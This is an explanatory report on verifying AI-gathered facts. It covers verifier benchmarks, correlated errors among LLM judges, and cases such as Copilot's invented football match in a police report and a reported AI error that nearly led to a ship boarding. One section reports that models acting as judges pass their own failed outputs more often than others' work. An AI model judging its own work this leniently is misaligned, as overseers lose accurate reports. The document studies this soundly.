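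When no record covers a claim, the adviser may have to look beyond the web. The adviser could call the fire department and ask the people who examined the buildings why the count fell from six to four.

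## How well automated verifiers and human checkers find errors

The adviser can phone the fire department about one number, but not about each of the 200 claims in a long report, so a program or a person reading quickly has to check most of them. A verifier is a program, often an AI agent, that judges whether a claim is supported or true. Both verifiers and people can accept false claims or reject true ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which error is more common.

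### How a verifier works

Most verifiers follow three steps.

1. **Split.** The program divides the text into claims. "The ban took effect in May and halved the number of fires" contains two.
2. **Retrieve.** It looks for evidence on each claim, either in the cited page or on the web.
3. **Judge.** A language model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict.

Two early programs set this pattern. FActScore, from 2023, split a text into small claims and checked them against retrieved evidence, according to *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026). SAFE, from 2024, used an AI agent to search the web for each fact, then combined the verdicts into one score for the whole text, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes. SAFE can make as many as 13 calls to check a single fact, according to *EAVer* (2026).

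Several successors were built to do the same job with less searching. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and judge all the claims in about one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident, and it reads longer stretches of each document because snippets often leave out relevant information. EAVer trains a small model to run the whole check as an agent. That model scored 74.05 out of 100 on one test set, against 72.21 for Claude Opus 4.8, which could not search.

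Search snippets are a poor basis for judging research claims. In the e-bike example, the correct count of four fatal battery fires appears only in the fire department's annual report, perhaps in a table near the end. A search is more likely to return a snippet with the newspaper's claim that battery fires were 30 percent of fatal fires, or six of 20. A verifier that reads only snippets would then reject the correct count.

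### Specialists tested with known answers

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and programs check claims from research agents' reports. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, each with at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Each student wrote six research questions in their own speciality. Three research agents wrote reports on these questions, and the student chose the three reports they felt most confident about judging. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students.

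The students had to judge claims against the whole research literature, not just the cited source. One report stated that a 2024 trial called PILLAR had found that 75 percent of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The press release it cited doesn't mention the trial, and a public register showed that the study was not due to finish until December 2025.

About a quarter of the claims were known-answer claims, which the researchers already knew to be true or false and hid among the others. They made the false ones by altering real sentences. In one case, they changed "about one" antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims and confirmed that the cited source supported them. The students knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

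Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8 percent. This figure is hard to interpret because 120 of the claims were unsupported. A checker who tossed a coin would be expected to score about 50 percent, but one who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 percent. The researchers had planned four unsupported claims for each supported one, a mix in which rejecting everything would have scored 80 percent.

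The students didn't know what proportion of the claims contained errors, and a checker who rejects everything also rejects every good claim, so their checking was not worse than useless. The number of planted errors they missed is more informative. The paper doesn't give this number, but their total of correct answers sets limits on it. They caught 64 of the 120 errors if they were right about all 23 supported claims, and 87 if they were wrong about all 23. They therefore missed between 28 and 47 percent of the planted errors, in subjects on which they had published.

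### Auditing an agent's arguments

Huang and colleagues then used their protocol, Audit-then-Score, to test whether specialists do better when they judge somebody else's case than when they build their own.

1. The specialist's own verdicts form the first version of the record.
2. A verifier agent judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the record, it submits its verdict with evidence.
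3. The specialist compares the two arguments and changes the record only if the agent's is stronger.
4. The researchers score the agent against the updated record, and a stronger agent starts the next round.

The researchers told the students that both they and the agents could be wrong, but not how good each agent was. The students worked alone in the first round, and three rounds of auditing followed. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8 to 80.4, then 85.3 and 90.9 percent. The final record was wrong on 13 of the 143 claims, so it missed at most 11 percent of the planted errors.

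The paper also breaks down how verdicts changed, in percentages that match the first audit. They convert to these counts:

| Before the audit | Claims | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Student and agent both right | 64 | All stayed right |
| Student wrong, agent right | 40 | Student corrected 32 |
| Student right, agent wrong | 23 | Student held firm on 19 |
| Student and agent both wrong | 16 | None corrected |

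The students accepted the agent's verdict in 80 percent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, but in only 17 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they had been right, so they weren't just deferring to it.

The agents' arguments may not have caused the whole improvement. The same hidden claims stayed in the set through all four rounds, and the paper describes no comparison group that looked again without seeing any arguments. A careful second look alone could correct many mistakes. Even a bare notice that an agent disagreed would point the student to the claims most likely to be wrong. And since most of the hidden claims were unsupported, students who became more suspicious in general would have scored higher. Separate scores for supported and unsupported claims would show how much suspicion contributed.

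An organisation that copied the protocol would get all these effects, so the final 90.9 percent is still encouraging. But if a second look accounts for most of the gain, the organisation could get most of it without running the agents. A fair test would give one group the disputed claims with the agents' arguments and another group the same claims without the arguments.

### What the newer verifier gains

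The strongest agents in the audits ran on Huang and colleagues' verifier, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report to understand a claim's context, plans several searches and summarises the documents it finds. It then searches each document for answers to detailed questions, because a summary may have left out the deciding fact. If it still doesn't have enough evidence, it runs more searches.

DeepFact-Eval correctly judged 83.4 percent of the 621 test claims, 27.5 percentage points more than SAFE. The table shows the two kinds of mistake separately. The paper reports the first two columns of results, and the third follows from the accuracy, precision and recall it reports, which imply that about 61 percent of the test claims were supported. All the programs except the one in the last row ran on GPT-4.1.

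| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting everything | about 61% | 100% | 0% | none |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 77% | negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | about 61% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | about 59% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 22% | $0.18 |
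| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 77% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 80% | not given |

SAFE caught about as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval, but it also rejected 59 percent of the supported ones because it treated a failed search as a sign that the claim had no support. DeepFact-Eval's 27.5-point gain over SAFE therefore comes entirely from rejecting fewer supported claims. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues turned into a verifier, was more accurate than SAFE because it accepted nearly everything, including almost four in five unsupported claims.

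Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost by 82 percent and lowers accuracy by seven points, which the paper calls a minor loss. But the share of unsupported claims that the program catches drops from about 77 to 56 percent, which makes checking claims together a poor choice if a missed error could harm someone.

The comparison also favours DeepFact-Eval because, in two of the three audits, the students read the program's arguments before settling the final labels. On three older test sets, whose labels it had not influenced, it agreed with the labels 85, 82 and 55 percent of the time. Reviewers re-examined a sample of 30 disagreements from the third set and sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28, so many of the old labels were probably wrong. However, they re-examined only disagreements, so any claim that the program and the old label both got wrong still counts as a success.

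### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate verifier can flag as many true claims as false ones if most of a report is correct. If a report has 200 claims, 20 of them false, a verifier that is right 90 percent of the time on both true and false claims would flag about 18 false claims and 18 true ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| True claims | 18 | 162 | 180 |
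| All claims | 36 | 164 | 200 |

The verifier flags 36 of the 200 claims, half of them wrongly, and misses two of the 20 false ones. With the same error rates, it would flag about 22 claims if only two were false, and about 20 of those flags would be wrong. If 60 were false, it would flag 68, and 54 of those flags would be right. The verifier therefore looks much worse when a report has few false claims.

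Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The verifier judges 90 percent of the 200 claims correctly, but so does a program that accepts all of them. When 10 percent of claims are wrong, *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore counts a verifier as useful only if its accuracy exceeds 90 percent. That standard is too strict for a verifier that chooses which claims a person should read. This one lets the adviser find 18 of the 20 errors by reading 36 claims instead of 200.

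At its measured rates, DeepFact-Eval would correctly flag about 15 errors in the same report, wrongly flag about 21 correct claims, and miss about five errors. SAFE would catch 16 errors but wrongly flag 107 correct claims, leaving the adviser with 123 claims to read. These estimates are rough because many of the errors in the test were deliberate alterations, and real errors may be easier or harder to catch.

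A program shouldn't automatically delete the claims it flags. In the 90 percent example, that would remove as many true statements as false ones, and some of the true ones might be warnings that the council needs. Separating "this is wrong" from "no evidence found" also helps. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* gives the verdict "not verified" when it has no reliable way to check a claim, so a person can see which claims still need work.

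### Two checkers that fail alike

How much a second checker helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, and they fail independently, only 4 percent of errors (0.2 × 0.2) will get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the second adds little, and in the worst case both miss the same 20 percent.

For most pairs of checkers, the correlation *ρ* between their misses is somewhere between 0, when the misses are unrelated, and 1, when they are identical. If each checker misses a share *p* of the errors, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

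Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations by asking LLM judges which of two responses was better. For ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, the average correlation was 0.21. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 it was 0.56, although the three come from different companies. These are the results for checkers that each miss 20 percent:

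| Correlation of misses | Errors both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% |
| 0.21 (ten judges from open models) | about 7% |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | about 13% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.56, together they miss 13 percent, compared with 4 percent if their misses were independent. The 0.56 figure comes from choosing between two responses, so the correlation for checking citations could be higher or lower.

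Faulty labels may also have raised the figure for the leading models. If the test set wrongly marks the worse response as better, all the good judges will appear to make the same mistake. When the researchers deliberately changed up to 10 percent of the labels, the correlation among their ten main judges stayed almost the same. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, while the leading models were wrong only 7 to 9 percent of the time, so a few bad labels would make up a much larger share of the leading models' apparent errors.

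Other studies also find that models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When *SLMJury* (2026) had small models debate their verdicts, no group did better than its strongest member, because a model that had been right could switch to another model's confident wrong verdict.

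People and programs may be a better combination. In the first audit in *DeepFact*, the students were wrong on 39 percent of the hidden claims and the agent on 27 percent. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 15 claims, and they were both wrong on 16. The sample is small and includes only one agent, but it suggests that a specialist and a program can make largely unrelated errors. The same reasoning favours pairing an LLM judge with a simple program such as urlhealth, which tests links without using a language model.

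### Judges and their own model's output

A research company may well use the same model to write a report and to check it. Models acting as judges tend to be lenient towards their own work, even on matters of fact. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that an ordinary program could test, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a particular test. This let them tell when a judge wrongly passed an answer.

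On the coding tests, most judges were more likely to pass a failure if their own model had written it. GPT-5 was an extreme case, about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97 percent of its verdicts correct, so this ratio is based on fairly few mistakes. Four of the 12 judges showed no clear bias, and one of them, Qwen-235B, seemed slightly stricter with its own work.

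A model checking its own work probably misses some errors because it repeats the misunderstanding that caused them. For example, it may misread a requirement while writing and again while checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the same mechanism with factual questions, where a model acting as judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given that answer itself.

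Style also affects automated judges' verdicts. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied four families of open models and never let a model judge its own text. Judges still gave text from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. They could also predict that text more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61 percent.

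Recent models still prefer their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and rank all eight answers to each without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places, so hiding the names doesn't eliminate the preference. But the models ranked overall quality, so the results don't show how many factual errors a judge would overlook.

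Self-checking can still help when the model is given the evidence. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), AI systems made 38 claims that a particular paper closely matched a research question, and 26 were wrong. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of the 26 wrong ones, but also three of the 12 correct ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models without outside feedback generally failed to correct their own reasoning, and sometimes made it worse. A developer who has to use the same model to gather and check facts should therefore give it the source text when it checks, and not just ask whether it is sure. Using another company's model as the checker avoids a model's preference for its own work, but the two models may share many errors.

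### What people do with citations

Most readers don't check citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in 1 percent of visits to pages with a Google AI summary. Web search is a casual setting, but professional reviewers aren't always thorough either. When Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 peer reviewers, 77 percent said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80 percent had never suspected a fake one.

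Reference links can increase trust even when nobody opens them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding references made people trust AI search results more, including when the references were wrong or invented.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it appeared in fields such as aviation before modern AI, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result. Telling people to check the output doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some of those who trusted the chatbot most checked its answers by asking the same chatbot.

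### An experiment on showing the evidence

How a product presents its evidence can greatly affect whether people catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30 percent of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an AI's explanation of the answer.

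| Evidence shown | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 41% |

The last column follows from each group's accuracy and how often it accepted an answer. People who read AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was similar to that of the other groups because they also accepted nearly all the correct ones. They were just as confident as the other groups.

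The explanations were unusually likely to mislead because the researchers had instructed the AI to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Explanations that gave the AI's actual assessment would probably do less harm. The wrong answers may also have been easier to spot than typical errors in a research report. One placed a Scottish study in Alberta, which is much more obvious than a missing word such as "fatal".

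The students in *DeepFact* also read AI arguments, but they usually weren't persuaded by the bad ones. They knew their subjects, had more time and had recorded their own verdicts before seeing the agent's. No experiment here measures the effects of these advantages separately, but the last is easy to copy, since a checker can read the source passage and write down a verdict before opening the verifier's.

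Time may be the hardest advantage to give human checkers. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that linked each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence. Participants had about 20 minutes for their tasks, and more than half said lack of time was an obstacle. One said the limit had led them to depend on the AI more and check less.

### Time and cost

Checking time depends mainly on how hard the claims are. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used several tools to check articles based on data. They took an average of 24.3 minutes to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes each. Building the *DeepFact* test took more than 400 hours of expert work for 944 claims. That is an average of at least 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, though some claims took hours.

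| Checker and material | Time per claim | Cost per claim | Time for 200 claims | Cost for 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, relevant paragraphs from a short article | 33 seconds | $0.11 | 1.8 hours | $22 |
| Public, full text of a short article | 46 seconds | $0.15 | 2.5 hours | $31 |
| People checking data-driven articles | 4 minutes | not given | 13.5 hours | not given |
| Specialists, claims from research reports | 25 minutes | $13 | 85 hours | $2,500 |
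| DeepFact-Eval, claims from research reports | not given | $1.16 | not given | $232 |

The costs for human checkers are based on the pay rates in the studies, $12 an hour for the public and about $30 for the specialists. A senior engineer or doctor would cost several times more. The times for the public are also a little too low, because Irons and colleagues counted only people's correct judgments.

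The specialists spent 65.5 percent of their hours on the first round, when they worked alone, and 34.5 percent on the three audits combined, partly because the number of claims that needed attention fell from 621 to 182. Auditing an agent's objections is therefore much quicker than starting from nothing, but the specialists had already studied every claim once before the audits began. Nobody has yet shown that specialists who only audit would do as well.

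## False AI-gathered facts in real safety decisions

The checkers in those experiments knew they were looking for errors, but an official who receives a finished report may not even know that an AI system helped produce it. In 2025 and 2026, false claims from AI tools reached a British police force's case for banning football fans and, according to CNN, a US military plan to board a Chinese ship. Official documents cover the first incident almost day by day, while nearly everything known about the second comes from one news report with unnamed sources.

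### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

On November 6, 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safety conditions for large events, had advised Aston Villa to give the visitors no tickets. The group relied mainly on material from West Midlands Police, some of which came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that searches the web.

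Two inquiries have reported on the case. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, sent the home secretary his preliminary findings in January 2026, after his team had collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. MPs followed in February with the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Together they give this sequence for October 2025:

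- **October 1:** Officers hold a video call with Dutch police about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody records the call. The officer who took notes by hand turns them into an email and disposes of the originals.
- **October 7:** The police brief the advisory group in person. Apart from a wrong number of burned flags, Cooke finds nothing materially inaccurate in what they said.
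- **October 8:** The police commander in overall charge recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend.
- **October 9:** The group's chair asks for a clearer explanation of why the police would prefer no away fans.
- **October 10:** The commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.
- **October 16:** The police give another spoken briefing, which leaves out those false claims. The group decides that the visitors should get no tickets.
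- **October 24:** After heavy public criticism, the group considers the question afresh, with a new written report from the police. The ban stays in place.

The October 24 report stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK on November 9, 2023, against West Ham United, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that one interviewee told the inspectors the claim came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The letter doesn't quote the query, so it is unclear whether Copilot made up the match from nothing or garbled a web page about a different one.

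An officer could have found the error in a minute or two by looking up Maccabi's results for that season. A European match in London should also have left traces such as a score, newspaper reports and a policing plan. The officer could also have phoned London's police to ask about the match.

### Seven more errors in the same report

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the October 24 report, and the invented match is only the first.

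| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Look up the results |
| 5,000 officers were on duty in the Netherlands | Dutch police put the number at 1,200 | Ask the Dutch police to confirm it in writing |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Trace the number to its origin |
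| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Ask the Dutch police where it happened |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags | Read the Dutch reports |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There is one report of an assault on one driver | Read the Dutch reports |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal | Read the Dutch reports |
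| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss | Read the Dutch reports |

The canal error swaps attacker and victim. The fan's attackers were apparently part of a pro-Palestinian group, and the official Dutch reports confirm what happened to the fan. West Midlands Police had already assessed those reports, so the last four checks required no new research.

The figure of 5,000 officers may be a correct number applied to the wrong city. Many of the errors that AI agents make are of this kind, but people can evidently make them without AI. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the October 1 call, but for an Israeli national team match in Paris. In the force's own records of the call, the number for Amsterdam was about 2,000. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later described the 5,000 to MPs as a "professional assumption".

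It isn't clear how many of the eight errors came from Copilot. Cooke traces only the match to it. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026) reported this finding as new. The committee doesn't identify all of those claims or say how many there were.

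Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The list supports this, since all seven errors about Amsterdam make the disorder look bigger or the Maccabi fans look more dangerous. If each error had been equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance of all seven exaggerating would be 1 in 128 (0.5<sup>7</sup>). The calculation is rough, because Cooke chose which errors to list and a single slanted source could have supplied several of them. But careless copying alone would probably have produced a few errors in the fans' favour.

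Confirmation bias and AI error can also reinforce each other. The *DeepTRACE* study found that research agents often answer one-sided questions with one-sided evidence. An officer who asks Copilot for examples of violence by Maccabi fans is likely to get them, and then has little reason to doubt them. The wording of the query would show whether this happened here, which is a good reason to save it.

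### Would the group have banned the fans anyway?

The invented match can't have caused the original decision, because it first appeared in a report eight days later. It may have helped keep the ban in place on October 24, though a bare statement that two teams once played each other is weak evidence of danger.

The other Copilot claims are harder to dismiss because some of them were in the letter of October 10, six days before the decision. Cooke also thinks the two commanders had the false claims in mind when they recommended the ban, including claims they had not yet written down.

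However, the police already preferred to have no away fans by October 9, before they sent the letter. Their other grounds included high-confidence intelligence from early September indicating that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, although the force gave this threat much less prominence than the fans' behaviour. The Dutch police had also said they never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. They confirmed this to the committee, but explained that they meant the clashes between fans and locals, not only the fans' conduct.

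The ban would therefore probably have gone ahead without Copilot. The AI search added detail that made a poorly supported case look well supported. The committee criticises the advisory group for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that the group had to ask for a justification afterwards, and for not questioning the police about events on the public record.

The written report of October 24 was the best chance to correct the record, because the chair had promised a completely fresh review and had asked for evidence strong enough to support the decision. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but some of the report's contents never went through it, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report.

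### Six weeks to trace one sentence

The errors came to light because somebody leaked the report. In November, *The Sunday Times* put some of the report's claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. On December 1, MPs asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On January 6 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. In a letter six days later, Sky Sports reported, he withdrew the explanation that he and an assistant chief constable had both given and named Copilot as the source.

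The committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose. Other people in the force had disclosed the use of Copilot by January 6, but nobody had told him. The committee still criticised him for not finding out, because MPs had asked about AI five weeks earlier.

The force took six weeks from the first question in Parliament to give the correct origin of one sentence. A note beside the sentence with the name of the tool, the query and the date would have answered the question at once. The same problem arose with a human source, the Dutch police. Cooke could not establish exactly what they had said on the call, because accounts differ and the original notes are gone.

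Guildford lost his job over the affair. In August 2026 the police conduct watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a member of staff.

### The Chinese ship

The second case took place in spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. CNN's Lillis and Cohen revealed it in September, and Schuler (2026) summarises their five-step account in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

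1. **Question.** An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. **Answer.** The system combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded, wrongly, that the ship was carrying components connected to a nuclear weapons programme.
3. **Formatting.** The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.
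4. **Action.** The report circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off.
5. **Discovery.** Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

The third step is source laundering within a single office. The analyst added no evidence about the cargo, but the finding now looked like part of a report whose author had weighed the sources. Readers believed it because they trusted the report format.

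The easiest check would have been to compare the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence about the manifest, line by line, before writing the report. This is the second of the five questions, whether the claim appears in the source. Officials apparently asked it only once aircraft were in the air. If the manifest did not mention such components, the analyst could still have reported a suspicion and said that a chatbot had inferred it and nobody had confirmed it.

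### How good is the evidence for the ship story?

Several news organisations have carried the story, but they all took it from CNN, so their reports are not additional evidence for it. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP reprinted in The Straits Times, cites CNN as its source, as do Schuler and The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

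The retellings also differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. AFP and Schuler say that officials found it and that the analyst had used the chatbot. They seem to have read CNN's article separately, so their agreement is reasonable evidence of what CNN wrote, though not of what happened. The Jerusalem Post probably merged the two roles.

CNN had four unnamed sources. According to The Jerusalem Post, two described the armed personnel and the other two described the aircraft. The four may have learned of the affair separately or from the same internal briefing. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, so the claim that the report was false also depends on these sources.

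These accounts contain no official confirmation or denial. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked for investigations by inspectors general, the officials who audit US government departments from within. Their letter, as quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), refers to "a public report" and a "potential AI-hallucination", so it offers no separate evidence, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and might be expected to know more than the press. The story deserves about a B2 on the Admiralty scale because CNN is usually reliable and the account is specific and plausible, but nobody has independently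 confirmed it.

The same letter shows how a claim that AI was to blame can go beyond the evidence. It also cites public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data in a US strike on Minab, in Iran. Six months before the letter, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans for the strike, which killed more than 150 people at an elementary school. Both accounts could be true, because people have to keep a targeting system's data up to date. An investigator who looked only for a faulty AI model might never ask who was responsible for the map data.

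### KPMG's report on AI agents

False AI-gathered facts also appear in reports that other organisations may use when they set policy. The consulting firm KPMG published "Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI", a report on how businesses use AI agents. According to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), GPTZero, which makes an AI-text detector, found numerous AI-generated errors and false claims in the report's case studies, and KPMG withdrew the report after the *Financial Times* covered the findings.

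GPTZero benefits commercially from such discoveries, but readers can check whether a statement about a business is false without trusting its detector. The easiest way to check a case study is to send it to the organisation it describes and ask whether it is accurate. Checking links would be less effective, since a case study can link to a genuine page about a company even if its account of how the company uses AI is invented.

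The same article raises a more serious worry about the Pentagon, which now uses AI to write some of the reports Congress requires from it. It is unclear how the Pentagon checks them. Congress uses these reports to oversee the military, so an error in one could mislead lawmakers.

### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Published cases are a poor sample of the errors that AI tools introduce, because they leave out errors that editors correct before publication and errors that nobody notices.

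The cases that become public also tend to involve claims that are easy to disprove or hard to ignore. Anyone can check that a football match never took place, and a report of nuclear components on a ship draws scrutiny. The e-bike report's false figure of 30 percent is harder to catch because it sounds reasonable and is close to a real statistic. A council that acted on it might never learn that it was wrong. Even the Birmingham errors might have stayed hidden without a leak and a national controversy.

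The two main cases also involve a search assistant and a chatbot, not research agents that write long reports with citations. An agent might have attached a link to the West Ham claim, and an officer who opened it could have noticed the problem. But an agent's report would have contained many more claims to check, and the link could have made the false one look more reliable.

None of these cases involves an AI developer or a regulator deciding whether an AI system is safe to release. Much of the evidence for such decisions is in internal documents, so outsiders have less chance of spotting a false fact than *The Sunday Times* had with a leaked police report.

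### Rules adopted afterwards

West Midlands Police suspended its use of Copilot, according to *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. The suspension alone may not change much. A member of the committee told the Commons, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), that the force had been considering using AI at the time but had not authorised it, so whoever ran the search was already acting without permission. A suspension helps if the force also blocks the software on its computers, but an officer can still use it on a phone.

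The College of Policing's later training course on Copilot deals with the error more directly. Checking the source, as the course instructs, would have caught the false claim about a West Ham match.

The government has been slower to change how advisory groups handle the material they receive. The committee wanted a review of official guidance to consider how far these groups should challenge the evidence they are given. In its reply, published as the Home Affairs Committee's *4th Special Report* (2026), the government promised to explore stronger guidance but left the details until further inspections were complete.

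The reports on the ship describe demands for investigation in the United States but no new rule. The Pentagon already had a principle that military AI should be traceable. In practice, according to CNN as cited by Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different systems under different safety procedures, and there is no single standard for verifying AI output. The number of users is growing, and a January 2026 strategy aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models. The senators complain that the strategy treats safeguards as obstacles to faster adoption.

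If the figure of 5,000 officers really came from a misremembered video call, rules about which tools people may use would not have caught it. The advisory group could have covered both human and AI errors by refusing any factual statement that did not name its source, without needing to know whether AI was involved. The police would then have had to look for a source for the West Ham match, and they wouldn't have found one. The equivalent for a military operation is to have someone who did not write the report examine the underlying intelligence before any aircraft take off.

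## Deciding what to check, with one statistic traced to its source

Specialists in *DeepFact* averaged 25 minutes per claim, so a report of 200 claims would take about 83 hours to check at that rate. An agent can find sources much faster than anyone can read them, and *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) describes the limited attention available for checking as a bottleneck for any system that retrieves many sources. A workable rule is to identify the claims that would change the decision if they were false, trace all of them to their origin, and check a random sample of the rest.

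### Finding the decisive claims

A claim is decisive if learning that it was false would change the organisation's choice. To find these claims, the council adviser can write down the reasons for the recommendation in a few sentences, list the claims each reason depends on, and consider what the organisation would choose if each one were false.

A striking number may have no effect on the decision. Suppose the council has agreed to ban indoor charging if batteries cause at least one in ten fatal fires. Six of 20 and four of 20 both exceed that threshold, so the fire department's correction wouldn't change the vote. But the ban covers only apartment buildings. If most of those batteries caught fire in shops and delivery depots, the ban wouldn't have prevented the deaths there. The adviser should therefore start by tracing the claim about where the fires started, even if the agent's report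 mentions it only in passing.

Claims that share an origin need to be tested together, because removing any one of them may seem to make no difference while the others remain. The adviser should also ask what the report leaves out, such as where residents would charge their bicycles after a ban, because an omitted fact can affect the decision as much as a false one.

### Comparing the cost of a check with its benefit

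A check is worth making if it costs less than it saves on average:

cost of checking < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, and *L* is the loss the council avoids by finding out before it votes. The amounts below are invented, and *d* is set at 80 percent.

| Claim | *p* | *L* | Average saving | Cost of check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
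| The fatal fires began in apartment buildings | 10% | $200,000 (a year of enforcing a useless ban) | $16,000 | $100 |
| E-bike sales in the city doubled in three years | 20% | $50 (a correction on the website) | $8 | $25 |

The adviser should check the first claim and leave the second to the sample, even though the second is twice as likely to be wrong. Even if the first claim had only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a $100 check would save $1,600 on average.

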